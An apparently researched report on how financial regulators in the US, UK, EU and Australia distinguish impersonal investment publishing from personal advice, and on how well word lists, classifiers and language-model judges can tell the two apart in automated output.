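The draft rule would have required an advisor who wrote a weekly periodical to register if he answered readers' telephone calls about how confident he was in his published recommendations, even if he knew nothing about the callers. It would also have required an advisor to register if he met clients in person and gave them all identical advice from a computer program. The final rule exempts uniform advice given by telephone or in person.

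One commenter predicted that new technology would keep forcing the CFTC to revise the draft's wording and that a test based on the method of communication would be hard to enforce. Others thought the draft was unconstitutional. The CFTC did not decide whether the objections were right. It dropped the condition because keeping it might have prolonged the First Amendment litigation, which was interfering with its fraud cases.

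The CFTC also refused to narrow the test it kept. One commenter wanted the test to cover only circumstances with which the advisor is "directly acquainted", a phrase from Justice White's opinion in *Lowe*. The CFTC disagreed, quoting an earlier ruling in *Taucher* that a professional can now exercise judgment for someone without any personal contact with them. A program that reads a client's file and sends a message fits that description well. But a chatbot that discusses corn with one person at a time could be exempt if nothing about that person affects its advice.

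### Eight examples and two identical faxes

The CFTC published eight examples with the final rule. The advisor has no power to trade clients' accounts in any of them, so the result depends entirely on whether the advice is tailored.

| Example | What the advisor sent | What the advisor knew about recipients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Newsletters, books and periodicals recommending specific trades | Nothing that affected the advice; everyone got the same | Exempt |
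| B | A daily instruction to buy or sell, with any stop, by e-mail, fax, website, telephone and in person | Nothing that affected the advice; everyone got the same | Exempt |
| C | Website advice on either agricultural or financial futures | Which of the two the visitor preferred | Exempt |
| D | Trading advice in answer to questions after a seminar | Nothing asked or received about the questioners | Exempt |
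| E | A seminar on trading, at a more advanced level for experienced groups | The audience's ability and knowledge, from a poll | Exempt |
| F | Faxes with different advice for different profiles, and similar advice for similar ones | Each client's income, debts, positions, goals, tolerance for risk and more | Must register |
| G | Answers to seminar questions about the coming week's trades | The same kinds of facts about each questioner | Must register |
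| H | Advice to a client whose account the advisor monitors | The client's positions and margin | Must register |

The second column does not predict the fourth. Examples B and F could involve identical faxes. Suppose the advisor in B runs a trading program on the morning's prices and faxes every client "Sell December corn, stop at $4.50". The advisor in F goes through the client profiles, decides that clients with small accounts and low risk tolerance should get out of corn, and faxes them the same message. Clients with more money get a different fax. Both advisors send the message to many people, but only the advisor in F has to register.

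The seminar speakers in D and G are a similar pair. A transcript of the whole exchange would show what the speaker asked before answering, but a copy of the answer alone would not.

Even a full list of what the advisor knew may not show whether the advice was tailored. The profile in example F includes the client's "preferred contracts for trading", which is close to what the website in C asks visitors who are choosing a service. The ability and knowledge covered by the poll in E are surely characteristics in the ordinary sense, yet the CFTC treats the seminar as untailored, presumably because the poll is used to set the level of the teaching and not to choose trades that suit a particular person.

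"Based on" describes a cause, so to know whether a message was based on a client's account, one would have to know whether the advisor would have written something else if the account had been different. The *Taucher* court could answer that question for the software because it knew that every user who entered the same prices and settings got the same result. A single message, on its own, doesn't show what the advisor would have written for a different account.

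### The least a text-only filter can get wrong

The limit implied by the two faxes follows from simple arithmetic. In a set of messages with exactly the same text, a share *q* is tailored. The operator wants to block those and pass the rest, but a text-only filter receives the same input every time, so it has no basis for treating one copy differently from another.

If the filter passes them all, it is wrong about the tailored share, *q*. If it blocks them all, it is wrong about the impersonal share, 1 − *q*. A filter could also block copies at random, each with probability *p*. Its average error rate is then

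(1 − *p*) × *q* + *p* × (1 − *q*).

The first term is the share of messages that are misses, and the second is the share that are false alarms. Their sum is a weighted average of *q* and 1 − *q*, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. Any text-only filter therefore misclassifies, on average, at least a fraction min(*q*, 1 − *q*) of the messages.

Suppose a company sends "Sell December corn, stop at $4.50" to 1,000 people, and that 300 of those messages are tailored.

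| Filter's policy | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Block half at random | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Block 90% at random | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Block all | 0 | 700 | 700 |

A text-only filter makes the fewest errors, 300, by passing everything. More training would not help, because even an ideal classifier would give every copy a score of 0.3, the right probability, and any threshold would then put all 1,000 on the same side. The table also shows that to catch 90% of the tailored messages, the filter has to block 90% of the lawful ones.

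If an operator considers one miss as bad as five false alarms, passing every copy is as bad as 1,500 false alarms, while blocking every copy causes 700. The operator should then block every copy, even though 700 people lose a message that the company could lawfully send without registering.

Unlike the theorem by Amer and colleagues, this limit sets a minimum on average error, and it also covers systems with a maximum output length.

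The limit matters more when the same text is often used for both tailored and untailored advice. Suppose the 1,000 corn messages belong to a stream of 10,000, and the wording of the other 9,000 makes clear whether they are tailored. A filter would then make at least 300 errors in 10,000 messages, or 3%. Short trading signals are often ambiguous, while long messages that mention the client's job, age and savings rarely are. An autonomous generator told not to mention clients' circumstances would produce more ambiguous text without making its advice less tailored.

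If all the copies are impersonal, *q* is zero and the minimum disappears. A company can ensure this through information isolation, which means building the system so that no reader's data can affect its output. But then the system's design, not the filter, keeps the advice impersonal.

### Other facts that are not on the page

The same arithmetic applies to any deciding fact that the wording doesn't reveal. Financial publishing law has several such facts. One is whether the writer is scalping, which only trading records would show. Another is how the publisher is paid. The *Taucher* court gave weight to the fact that the publishers had no financial stake in their customers' gains or losses.

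One of Taucher's payment options depended partly on "billable profits", but these were theoretical profits on a single contract, calculated from average prices, and every subscriber on that plan paid the same fee whatever they had actually made. Taucher had also referred subscribers to a broker, but he did not consider their individual circumstances and had no authority over their accounts. The court needed evidence about fees and referrals to establish this, because the trading advice itself would not have shown it.

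The text also doesn't show whether an advisor controls the client's account. According to the CFTC, authority to trade for a client creates a business relationship that "goes beyond speech", so requiring registration in that case raises no First Amendment issue. It also wants advisors to register if they manage a client's trading informally, even when the client formally approves each trade. The message "Sell December corn" might be a suggestion or a formality before a trade that the client always approves.

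The publication schedule can also matter, as the courts' disagreement over alerts triggered by market events showed. The list of recipients can matter too. Uniform distribution was central to the publishers' success in *Taucher*, but in example F wide distribution is no defence if the advisor chose the recipients by their profiles.

### Advice spread over several messages

A filter that checks one message at a time can also miss tailored advice, because each message may be impersonal on its own. Suppose a commodities website has three public articles. One recommends that accounts under $20,000 hold no more than two corn contracts, another explains how to close a futures position early, and the third argues that corn prices will fall before December. An AI system with access to a client's account finds $15,000 and five corn contracts, and sends the client the three articles in a row.

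The system picked the articles because of the client's positions, and the client will understand that they should sell at least three contracts. Under the CFTC's rule, that looks like tailored advice, even though all of the text was already public. Securities law is less clear, since *Lingley* allowed Seeking Alpha to match published warnings to subscribers' portfolios.

Counting errors per message makes this kind of failure look small. Suppose the website sends out each article 1,000 times a month, and ten clients get all three because of what is in their accounts. A filter that examines each article separately makes the fewest errors by passing every copy. It is then right about 990 of every 1,000 copies but misses all ten cases of advice. Li and colleagues' conversations about bonds raise the same problem.

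Brokerage regulators already expect firms to read messages together. According to FINRA's *Notice to Members 01-23*, whether a broker's message is a recommendation depends partly on the facts around it, such as an accompanying explanatory message. FINRA and the SEC also treat certain actions by brokers as implicit recommendations, according to FINRA's answers to common questions about its suitability rule. A filter may have no text to check in those cases.

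An Australian court dealt with advice that built up over several contacts. Two companies in the Westpac banking group wanted members of their retirement funds to move savings held elsewhere into those funds. They wrote to the members, then phoned them using a script. *High Court finds for ASIC in case about personal financial advice*, a post on the legal blog CommBar Matters, reports that each call began with a statement that everything in it was "general in nature" and would not take the member's personal financial needs into account. The appeal concerned conversations with 14 members.

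Thomson Reuters' *Corporations Law Noticeboard February 2021* (2021) reports that an intermediate court found that Westpac had implicitly recommended the move to a particular customer and that this was personal advice. Westpac appealed and lost. Under the definition at issue in the High Court of Australia's *Westpac Securities Administration Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2021), advice is personal if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have considered one or more of the recipient's objectives, financial situation and needs.

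The Australian definition depends on what the recipient could reasonably expect, whereas the CFTC's depends on what the advisor actually used. A company that telephoned every client with the same pitch might be exempt under the CFTC's example B and still give personal advice in Australia, if its existing relationship with the clients led them to think it had considered their situation. A filter would need information about that relationship and could not rely on the disclaimer at the start of the script.

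### Giving the filter more information

This limit applies only to a filter that receives only the text. An operator can also give the filter records that supply some of the missing facts, and a bank or brokerage will already have most of these records.

| Extra input | What it supplies | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | What the reader disclosed, and what the replies amount to together | Facts on file that nobody mentioned |
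| The reader's data | The circumstances that the advice might fit | Whether the generator used them |
| The generator's inputs | Whether the reader's data could have affected the text | Whether they actually did |
| The distribution list | Who else received the text | Why the operator chose those recipients |
| A log of release times | The publication schedule | Whether the operator timed a release to profit from it |
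| Contracts and account permissions | Formal control of accounts | Informal control |
| The publisher's trading and payment records | Its interest in what it recommends | Holdings under another name |

Suppose the filter gets the distribution list for the corn messages, which shows that 650 of the 1,000 copies went to the entire mailing list. None of those were tailored. Of the 350 sent to people individually, 300 were tailored and 50 were the standard message, sent to new subscribers who had missed the mailing. The filter can now pass the 650 and block the 350, reducing its errors from 300 to 50. If it also has a record showing that the generator had access to a client's file in exactly the 300 tailored cases, it can classify all 1,000 correctly.

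Extra information can never raise the minimum error, because a filter can ignore it. Even when the minimum is zero, a filter can still make mistakes. It has to distinguish a preference for agricultural futures from a client profile, as the CFTC did in examples C and F, and a language-model judge with all the records may get this wrong.

The reader's data can also mislead a filter that doesn't know what the generator had access to. A newsletter warning about corn will fit some subscribers' accounts by coincidence. An operator could test whether the advice is tailored by running the generator again with the same prices and a different client's file. If the recommended trade changes, the advice probably depends on the file. But language models often vary their answers anyway, so the operator would have to compare several runs, which means testing the generator as well as filtering its output.

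Some of these extra inputs would be counterproductive for a publisher. A publisher that knows nothing about its readers would have to collect information about their holdings before a filter could compare them with an article, and it would then have the very information used to tailor advice. Readers might also object. Many of Miner's subscribers had asked him not to give their names to other parties, which would include an outside company running a filter on the mailing list.

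## How do regulators tell automated advice from automated information?

A US brokerage firm is already registered, so its main concern about automated messages is whether any of them are *recommendations*. In 2001, a broker who recommended a security needed reasonable grounds to believe that it suited that particular customer, but this didn't apply if the broker only carried out an order or passed on information. By then brokers' websites were producing alerts, rankings and lists of stocks, and people disagreed about whether the rule applied online.

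The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' regulator that became part of FINRA in 2007, gave guidance on what counts as a recommendation in *Notice to Members 01-23*, which is still on FINRA's website. The notice sets no bright line. Firms have to look at the "content, context, and presentation" of a message or set of messages. An important factor is whether a customer would reasonably see a "call to action", meaning a suggestion to make a trade. The test is objective, so the firm's intentions don't decide the result. The more closely a firm tailors a message to one customer or a targeted group, the more likely it is to be a recommendation.

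NASD gave eight examples, which form rough pairs.

| Generally not a recommendation | Generally a recommendation |
|---|---|
| An online library of research reports, some of which say "buy" or "sell" | An e-mail telling customers to invest in a sector, such as technology, and urging them to buy from a list of "buy"-rated stocks |
| A search engine that ranks stocks and funds by whatever criteria the customer picks | An e-mail or pop-up that encourages targeted customers to buy a security |
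| A screening tool that lists all securities meeting broad, objective criteria | A tool that takes a customer's goal, age, finances and risk tolerance and lists securities to buy or sell |
| News alerts about a customer's own stocks, with the scope chosen by the customer | A specific suggestion to buy or sell, based on data mining of the customer's activity |

The customer decides what to look for in the examples on the left, while the firm decides what to suggest in those on the right. A research report with a "buy" rating on a stock is not a recommendation while it is only in the online library, but it may become one if the firm sends it to a customer and urges them in a note to act on it.

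Whether a tool's output counts as advice also depends on how the software is designed. A screening tool can list every company in a sector with 25% annual earnings growth without the list counting as advice, as long as the firm hasn't programmed it to favor stocks that the firm trades in or already rates a "buy". A tool with that bias could produce the same list as a neutral one.

A recommendation does not have to be tailored to an individual customer. NASD warned that an e-mail urging a large group of customers to invest in a security can trigger the suitability duty, though a newsletter publisher like Lowe could print the same words without registering. NASD also told firms to review unrequested messages about securities with the same care whether an employee chooses to send them or a computer program sends them automatically.

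A language-model judge could apply much of this test. All four examples on the right suggest trades, mostly in plain words, so a judge could detect the suggestion without information about the data mining behind it. Most of a text-only filter's mistakes would probably be false alarms on the left, where it would block research reports that customers had looked up themselves. It would also miss the biased screening tool, because that tool's output is just a list of companies.

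The duty has changed since 2001, but the meaning of "recommendation" has mostly stayed the same. FINRA replaced the old suitability rule with its Rule 2111 in 2012. Since June 2020, brokers advising retail customers have had to follow the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which requires them to act in the customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. The SEC chose to keep the existing approach to defining the term, which considers whether a communication is a call to action and how closely it is tailored to the customer. NASD's examples are therefore still useful for identifying recommendations, although the duty attached to a recommendation is now stricter.

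### Rules for robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is a program that asks an investor questions online, recommends a portfolio and usually manages it. In February 2017, the SEC's staff published guidance for these services on disclosure, questionnaires and compliance.

Robo-advisers should tell clients that an algorithm manages the account, and explain the assumptions behind it, where it may fail and how much humans are involved. Their client questionnaires should gather enough information to support suitable advice. The staff had seen questionnaires that gave clients no chance to explain an answer, and suggested that firms design theirs to catch inconsistent answers. Firms should also test the algorithm before they use it, monitor it afterwards and supervise any outside company that supplies it.

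The guidance is for firms that are already registered advisers, and it covers how to advise well. It doesn't define when a program's output becomes advice, so operators can't use it to determine whether they are advisers or publishers.

A robo-adviser has to learn enough about its clients to advise them properly, while a publisher is safest learning nothing about its readers. A website that asks six questions about a visitor's finances and then names a fund could therefore be treated as an adviser and faulted for asking too little.

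In June 2022, the SEC asked the public whether certain information providers are investment advisers. It asked about index providers, which choose the securities that index-tracking funds then buy, and model-portfolio providers, which publish mixes of investments that advisers can copy into clients' accounts. It also asked about pricing services, which estimate the value of securities that rarely trade.

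All three sell text or numbers that may be the same for every customer. The SEC was interested in how much discretion the provider exercises and whether it designs a product for one particular user. It was also concerned that staff could trade ahead of index changes they knew were coming, which resembles the scalping problem in newsletters. A filter could not detect any of this from a list of securities and percentages. The SEC was only requesting comments, so these providers' legal status did not change.

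### "Suitable for you" in Britain and the EU

The UK order that lists regulated financial activities defines a *personal recommendation* in Part II (Specified Activities). It must recommend a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular investment, and must be either "presented as suitable for the person to whom it is made" or "based on a consideration of the circumstances of that person". A recommendation issued "exclusively to the public" does not count.

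A recommendation is personal if it either presents an investment as suitable for the customer or is based on the customer's circumstances. Suppose a chatbot that knows nothing about a customer writes, "This fund is right for you." That is probably a personal recommendation, because it presents the fund as suitable. If a chatbot reads a customer's file, picks a fund to match and writes only, "Buy this fund," that is also a personal recommendation, because it chose the fund based on the customer's circumstances.

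A good classifier would catch the first chatbot's message but not the second's, while information isolation would stop only the second's. A UK firm that wants to avoid making personal recommendations therefore has to control both its system's wording and what information it can access.

The medium "should make no difference", according to *Personal recommendations and related activities* (2024) in the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) Handbook. The Handbook adds that advice in periodicals, broadcasts and other news services will generally not be personal.

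The EU rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 9 Investment advice* has the same two tests and the same exception. The EU's earlier rules also exempted recommendations issued exclusively through "distribution channels". Lawmakers dropped those words from the current version, which has applied since 2018. They explained in its preamble that a recommendation sent only over the internet, such as a firm's e-mail to a specific person, could still be personal.

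Commentary that an autonomous generator posts on an open web page normally falls within the public exception. A private reply to one user is hard to describe as issued exclusively to the public, even if the system would tell anyone else the same thing. But the reply counts as personal only if the system also presented the investment as suitable for that user or considered the user's circumstances.

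The word "exclusively" also matters for the publisher who posts an article for each of 1,024 investor profiles and sends each subscriber the matching one. Under *Lingley*, the publisher could argue that every article was available to everyone. That argument looks weaker in Britain or the EU, because the publisher also sent each article to particular people based on their circumstances.

### The same page from two different firms

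In Britain, the legal status of a text can also depend on the publisher's licence. The personal-recommendation test applies only to firms with suitable FCA authorization. It covers only "a subset" of the advisory activities that count for everyone else, according to the FCA Handbook's *PERG 8.24 Advising on investments*. The wider definition covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if it isn't personal.

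In one of the FCA Handbook's worked examples, a firm gives customers a list of products and material about risk categories, and prompts them to think about which category best fits their circumstances. If the firm has the right authorization, this is not a personal recommendation, because customers match themselves to a category. Without that authorization, the same material is likely to be regulated advice, because it includes value judgments about the merits of products.

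The unauthorized firm could therefore be giving regulated advice without permission, using the same web page. The page's wording doesn't reveal whether a firm is authorized, but that information is easy to build into a filter. A firm's permissions are the same for every message it sends, so its lawyers can check them once and write the filter's policy to match.

Britain has a separate exclusion for publishers without authorization, which covers newspapers, websites and similar services unless their principal purpose, taken as a whole, is to give investment advice or to lead people to trade. This closely resembles the test Justice White preferred in *Lowe*, and it reverses the American result for a stock-tip newsletter. An American operator who moved a lawful tip sheet to London could therefore need a licence there, even if its software had no information about any reader. A classifier could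 estimate a publication's principal purpose fairly well from a few months of articles.

### A licence for ready-made suggestions

British firms had been holding back guidance for fear of straying into regulated advice, much as a filter set to avoid misses also blocks permitted content. Customers who couldn't afford an adviser got little help. The FCA responded by creating a new licensed service called *targeted support*, which lies between general information and personal advice. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) set out near-final rules, and the service became available on April 6, 2026.

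A firm defines segments of consumers with common characteristics, prepares a suggestion for each segment, and gives it to people who fit. According to a summary of the rules by the law firm A&O Shearman, the suggestion has to be suitable for an individual in the segment, but without a separate assessment of each person. The summary describes this as a one-off service with no ongoing check that the suggestion still suits the customer.

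Suppose a firm defines a segment of people with large cash savings, no debts and no investments, and suggests one of its funds to everyone in it. Under the CFTC's approach to futures, similar advice given to clients with similar profiles counts as tailored. The UK treats such suggestions as a separate category with its own permission and suitability standard.

JD Supra's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support For Pensions* reports that the FCA also changed its rules to stop firms from defining customer segments with the kind of detail that full investment advice would use. This limit directly addresses the problem of 1,024 profiles, though someone still has to decide how much detail is too much.

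Output filters could be unusually useful here. Because the firm writes its suggestions in advance, a simple program can check that each outgoing message exactly matches an approved one. The firm would lose that certainty if it let a language model rephrase the suggestions. A classifier could also watch for subjects that are off limits, including combining several pensions and suggesting a particular annuity (a contract that pays a regular income for life). But the firm needs the customer's data to tell whether they belong in the segment, because no check on the text can show that.

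On December 2, 2026, the FCA published final rules for a further category, advice of limited scope, in *PS26/27* (2026). The rules will allow a firm to make a recommendation about one need without assessing a client's entire finances, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026). They take effect on June 2, 2027.

From then on, a customer who reads "Consider moving some of your cash into this fund" could in principle be getting targeted support, limited advice or full advice, depending on how much the firm looked at before making the suggestion.

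### What the customer might expect

In Australia, too, advice can count as *personal advice* in two ways. One is the test from the Westpac case, which depends on what a reasonable person might expect the provider to have considered. The other, in the statute as the law firm TurksLegal quotes it, covers advice given to a person, "including by electronic means", if the provider has actually considered one or more of that person's objectives, financial situation and needs.

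The Westpac case was decided entirely on expectation, because the callers had not actually considered the fund members' circumstances. According to TurksLegal, the factors that persuaded the High Court of Australia included the subject matter of the advice and Westpac's relationship with its members.

The callers also used a sales technique called "social proofing". The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which brought the case, argued that the technique made customers comfortable accepting the offer without thinking about their personal circumstances, according to Thomson Reuters' *High Court rules Westpac super switching campaign was “personal advice”*. Neither Westpac company had a licence to give personal advice. ASIC reported after the judgment that they had also broken their duties to act in clients' best interests and to act honestly, efficiently and fairly.

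Information isolation would not have protected Westpac. Suppose an Australian bank builds a chatbot with no access to customers' accounts. A customer asks about an old retirement fund, and the chatbot replies, "Most people like to bring their savings together, and I can start that for you now." The chatbot has not considered anything about the customer, but the customer knows that the bank holds their account and might reasonably expect the bank to have looked at it. A word-list filter would probably allow the reply, while a judge model given information about the bank's relationship with its customers might well block it.

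### Impressions are easier to check than causes

The table below shows how much each test depends on wording, on the reader's reasonable impression and on the information used.

| Category | Wording | Reader's reasonable impression | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation by a US broker | One factor | The central question | Tailoring makes a recommendation likelier |
| Tailored advice under the CFTC's rule | Not decisive | Not decisive | Decisive |
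| Personal recommendation in the UK and EU | Part of how the firm presents the investment | Enough, if the firm presents the investment as suitable for the person | Enough by itself |
| Personal advice in Australia | One factor | Enough by itself | Enough by itself |

The UK and EU also exempt recommendations issued exclusively to the public, which depends on distribution.

A reader forms an impression from what they can see and already know. An operator can give the filter nearly all of that, including the conversation, the screen layout, the company's name and its relationship with its customers. If two messages create different reasonable impressions, something visible to the reader must differ, and the operator can give that to the filter too. This mostly removes the minimum error caused by identical texts. The error remains under the CFTC's test, because two clients can have the same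 experience even though only one client's file affected the advice.

This makes impression tests better suited to a language-model judge, but they are still hard to apply. In the Westpac case, the trial judge found that the calls were general advice, but the appeal judges and all five judges who heard the case in the High Court disagreed. A filter would have to predict how a court will think a reasonable person would understand its output, and experienced judges differed on that kind of question even with the whole record.

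A reply's legal category may also change as people's expectations of software change. A customer in 2014 might have assumed that a recorded message was not based on their circumstances. Someone who has used a banking app that analyzes their spending could reasonably assume that an automated reply is, so a reply that was legally impersonal may become personal even if its text and the system behind it stay the same. An operator would need to revise the filter's policy as customers' experience changes.

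### What a disclaimer can do

An output filter can easily add "This is not personal advice" to every message because doing so requires no judgment, but the disclaimer has little legal effect.

NASD told brokers that a disclaimer does not remove their suitability duty if a customer would reasonably view the message as a recommendation. It still encouraged firms to explain the limits of their tools, and accepted that telling customers that general information does not reflect their own finances "may help clarify" that it isn't a recommendation. So a disclaimer is one part of the context, and a strong call to action can outweigh it.

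Westpac lost although the disclaimer at the start of its calls was true. A false disclaimer deserves even less weight, because a true one can fail to correct the impression created by the rest of a conversation.

When the test depends on what information the provider used, a disclaimer can't help and could make matters worse by misleading the client about where the suggestion came from.

British firms that provide targeted support have to label it as such, and a filter can easily check for the label. But the label doesn't create the legal category, and a firm without the FCA's permission can't get it by adding the label.

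Disclaimers are most useful on text that is already impersonal. A newsletter publisher can remind subscribers that the author knows nothing about them, which may stop some from treating a general tip as personal advice. A disclaimer takes almost no effort to add, so a publisher should probably include one but not rely on it.

### Where regulators put general-purpose chatbots

The FCA distinguishes between tools by their purpose. In its March 2026 report on its "perimeter", the boundary of what it regulates, the FCA said that people who use general-purpose models such as ChatGPT or Claude are not receiving regulated advice. They also lack access to the UK's financial ombudsman and compensation scheme. By contrast, a language model deployed specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter".

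The same answer to the same question could therefore be unregulated in a general chatbot and regulated in an advice app. The treatment of ChatGPT offers little protection to an operator who builds a generator specifically to write about investments. Such an operator has to rely on the exceptions for publications and public recommendations, and on keeping the generator's replies impersonal.

In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the solicitor Gareth Fatchett argues that the regulator's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". His argument has some merit, because an AI company without FCA authorization is subject to the wider definition of advice, which doesn't require the advice to be personal. A chatbot that tells a user why a particular share is worth buying seems to be giving advice under that definition, even if its maker designed it to answer questions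 about everything.

The FCA could reply that the law regulates only activities carried on by way of business, and that a company selling a general assistant is not in the business of advising on shares. This argument is reasonable while investment questions are a small part of what the assistant does, but it becomes harder to make if the company adds features for linking brokerage accounts or markets the assistant to investors.

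Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive, examined the problem in a wider report for the regulator's board, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). According to Insurance Journal (2026), Mills warned that personal recommendations from a chatbot could blur the boundary between information and advice, and that continuous, adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice. A classifier that scores one reply at a time would be badly suited to such a service, because much of what makes the recommendations personal would be how they change as the chatbot learns about the user.

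The Mills Review found the present approach of regulating activities broadly sound, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), and did not propose extending the perimeter straight away. It recommended that the FCA launch a short study, within three to six months, of general-purpose models operating outside its remit.

The FCA has since concentrated on disclosure to consumers. In an October 2026 speech, its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, asked providers of general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA set no deadline. Three days later, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported that Sara Woodroffe,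 the FCA's head of consumer investments, had ruled out campaigning for new AI legislation despite the risks.

These disclaimers have a different purpose from Westpac's. In the FCA's view, the chatbots are already outside its remit, so a notice would inform users that they lack protection without changing the advice's status. In an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, EconoTimes reports. In the same research, 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on AI output, and 32% thought they could get compensation if it went wrong, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*.

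Those beliefs are mistakes for the FCA to correct under UK law, but a similar survey might help a claimant under a test like Australia's. People who believe a chatbot is regulated don't necessarily expect it to have considered their finances, but they may easily do so, particularly after telling it about their income and debts.

In November 2026, the FCA also published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents in financial services. An agent that can place a trade raises the question from *Vartuli* and Weiss Research again, because the customer may never read the text that a filter approved.

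In the US, FINRA's rules bind its member firms, so they cover a broker's chatbot but not a general-purpose one run by a technology company. The relevant law for that company is the Investment Advisers Act, including its exclusion for publishers. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, including AI, to steer investors. Those rules would also have covered only regulated firms, and the SEC withdrew them in June 2025.

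The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, warned retail investors in March 2025 not to rely solely on AI tools for investment decisions. The warning does not cover when the operator of such a tool needs a licence. To determine that, the operator still has to apply the EU's definition of a personal recommendation to its own system.

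## How well do word lists and classifiers recognise advice?

An operator who has worked out which legal definition applies still has to turn it into something a filter can use. A word-list filter needs a list, a classifier needs labeled examples, and a language-model judge needs a written policy.

### From text to verdict

A word-list filter first normalizes the text, usually by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation, so "BUY!" becomes "buy". Then it searches for each entry on the list and blocks the text if it finds one. The operator has to choose whether the filter matches whole words or strings of letters. Matching whole words misses "buying" unless the list includes that too, while matching strings finds "sell" in "counsellor" and "should" in "shoulder".

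A classifier turns the text into numbers, combines them into a score and compares the score with a threshold. In one of the simplest designs, every word has a weight. The program adds the weights of the words in the text to a fixed starting value to get a total, *z*, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose the starting value is −2, "buy" has a weight of 1.5, "you" and "should" each have a weight of 1, and all other words have a weight of 0. For "You should buy wheat", *z* is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. For "Investors buy wheat", *z* is −0.5 and the score is 0.38. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks only the first sentence.

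Training sets the word weights by adjusting them until examples labeled as advice get high scores and the rest get low ones. Modern classifiers replace these weights with a neural network that processes words in context, so they can distinguish "don't buy" from "buy". They still learn from labeled examples.

A language-model judge reads the policy and the text together. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models built to do this. They interpret the developer's policy each time they classify a text, so the developer can change the rule by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model. The judge normally gives its reasons along with a verdict. In the BlackRock tests, Li and colleagues asked the judge for a probability for each verdict, an overall confidence score and two to four sentences of reasoning.

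Having a judge model read every item takes time and computing power. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal judge should examine. A social network has to limit the judge's reading in this way, but a newsletter that publishes forty items a day can have a judge read all of them.

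### Six messages and a four-word list

The six messages below are illustrations modeled on the CFTC's worked examples. The operator wants to block only tailored advice, and its word list contains "buy", "sell", "should" and "recommend".

| Message | Background | Tailored? | Word list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy March wheat at Monday's open." | Sent to every subscriber | No | Blocks | False alarm |
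| "You chose agricultural futures. Today's signal: sell corn." | The visitor picked one of two services on a website | No | Blocks | False alarm |
| "A stop order limits a loss by closing the position at a set price." | Sent to everyone at a trading seminar | No | Passes | Correct |
| "On your income, you should stay out of cattle this week." | The speaker first asked about the questioner's finances | Yes | Blocks | Correct |
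| "With so little margin, closing three of your five corn contracts would be wise." | The advisor monitors the client's account | Yes | Passes | Miss |
| "Reduce corn to two contracts." | Faxed only to clients with small accounts | Yes | Passes | Miss |

The list gets four of the six messages wrong because "buy" and "sell" are words about trading, which newsletters and advisers both discuss. Adding words fixes some mistakes and causes others. For example, "closing" would catch the message about margin but would also block the explanation of stop orders. Six hand-picked messages can't show how often a real list would fail.

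A list containing only the word "your" would get five of the six right, because tailored advice often mentions the reader's affairs. It would also block "Ask your broker about fees" and still pass the fax about reducing corn.

A classifier could learn to detect a fact about the reader next to a suggested trade. It could then pass the wheat message and block the messages about income and margin. The website's message is harder to classify because "You chose agricultural futures" looks like a fact about the reader. The classifier would need many labeled examples to learn that this kind of preference doesn't count.

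More training wouldn't help with "Reduce corn to two contracts", since a newsletter could print the same words for everyone.

### Bloomberg's test of existing filters

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg tested how well general-purpose filters handle financial content. They used data from four red-teaming events, where participants tried to get unsafe answers out of financial question-answering systems. The events produced 10,400 questions and 7,340 answers. At least three trained annotators normally labeled each question and answer, and the majority label was used.

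The team tested two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, Nvidia's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. It ran each filter once with its standard instructions and once with financial categories added. It also ran the filters on 649 ordinary business questions, written by experts, that no filter should block.

| Filter | Advice and transaction questions caught | All unsafe answers caught | Ordinary questions blocked |
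|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, standard | 1% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, standard | 32% | 12% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS, standard | 5% | 11% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma, standard | 0% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard, expanded | 1% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, expanded | 35% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS, expanded | 16% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, expanded | 73% | 25% | 32.8% |

The scoring in the first column of results is lenient, because a filter got credit for flagging a question for any reason. "Should I buy SPY today?", about a fund that tracks the US stock market, got past almost every setup except the expanded ShieldGemma. That filter caught the most, but it also blocked about 213 of the 649 ordinary questions. Fewer than one in five of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

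An output filter has to check answers, but all the filters caught a smaller share of unsafe answers than of unsafe questions. Gehrmann and colleagues note that answers tend to be long and nuanced.

A filter with better instructions could probably beat these numbers. The team's published addition to AEGIS's instructions covers helping users to transact, for instance by suggesting brokers or trading strategies. It doesn't mention questions about whether to buy or sell, so AEGIS may have missed some of them for that reason.

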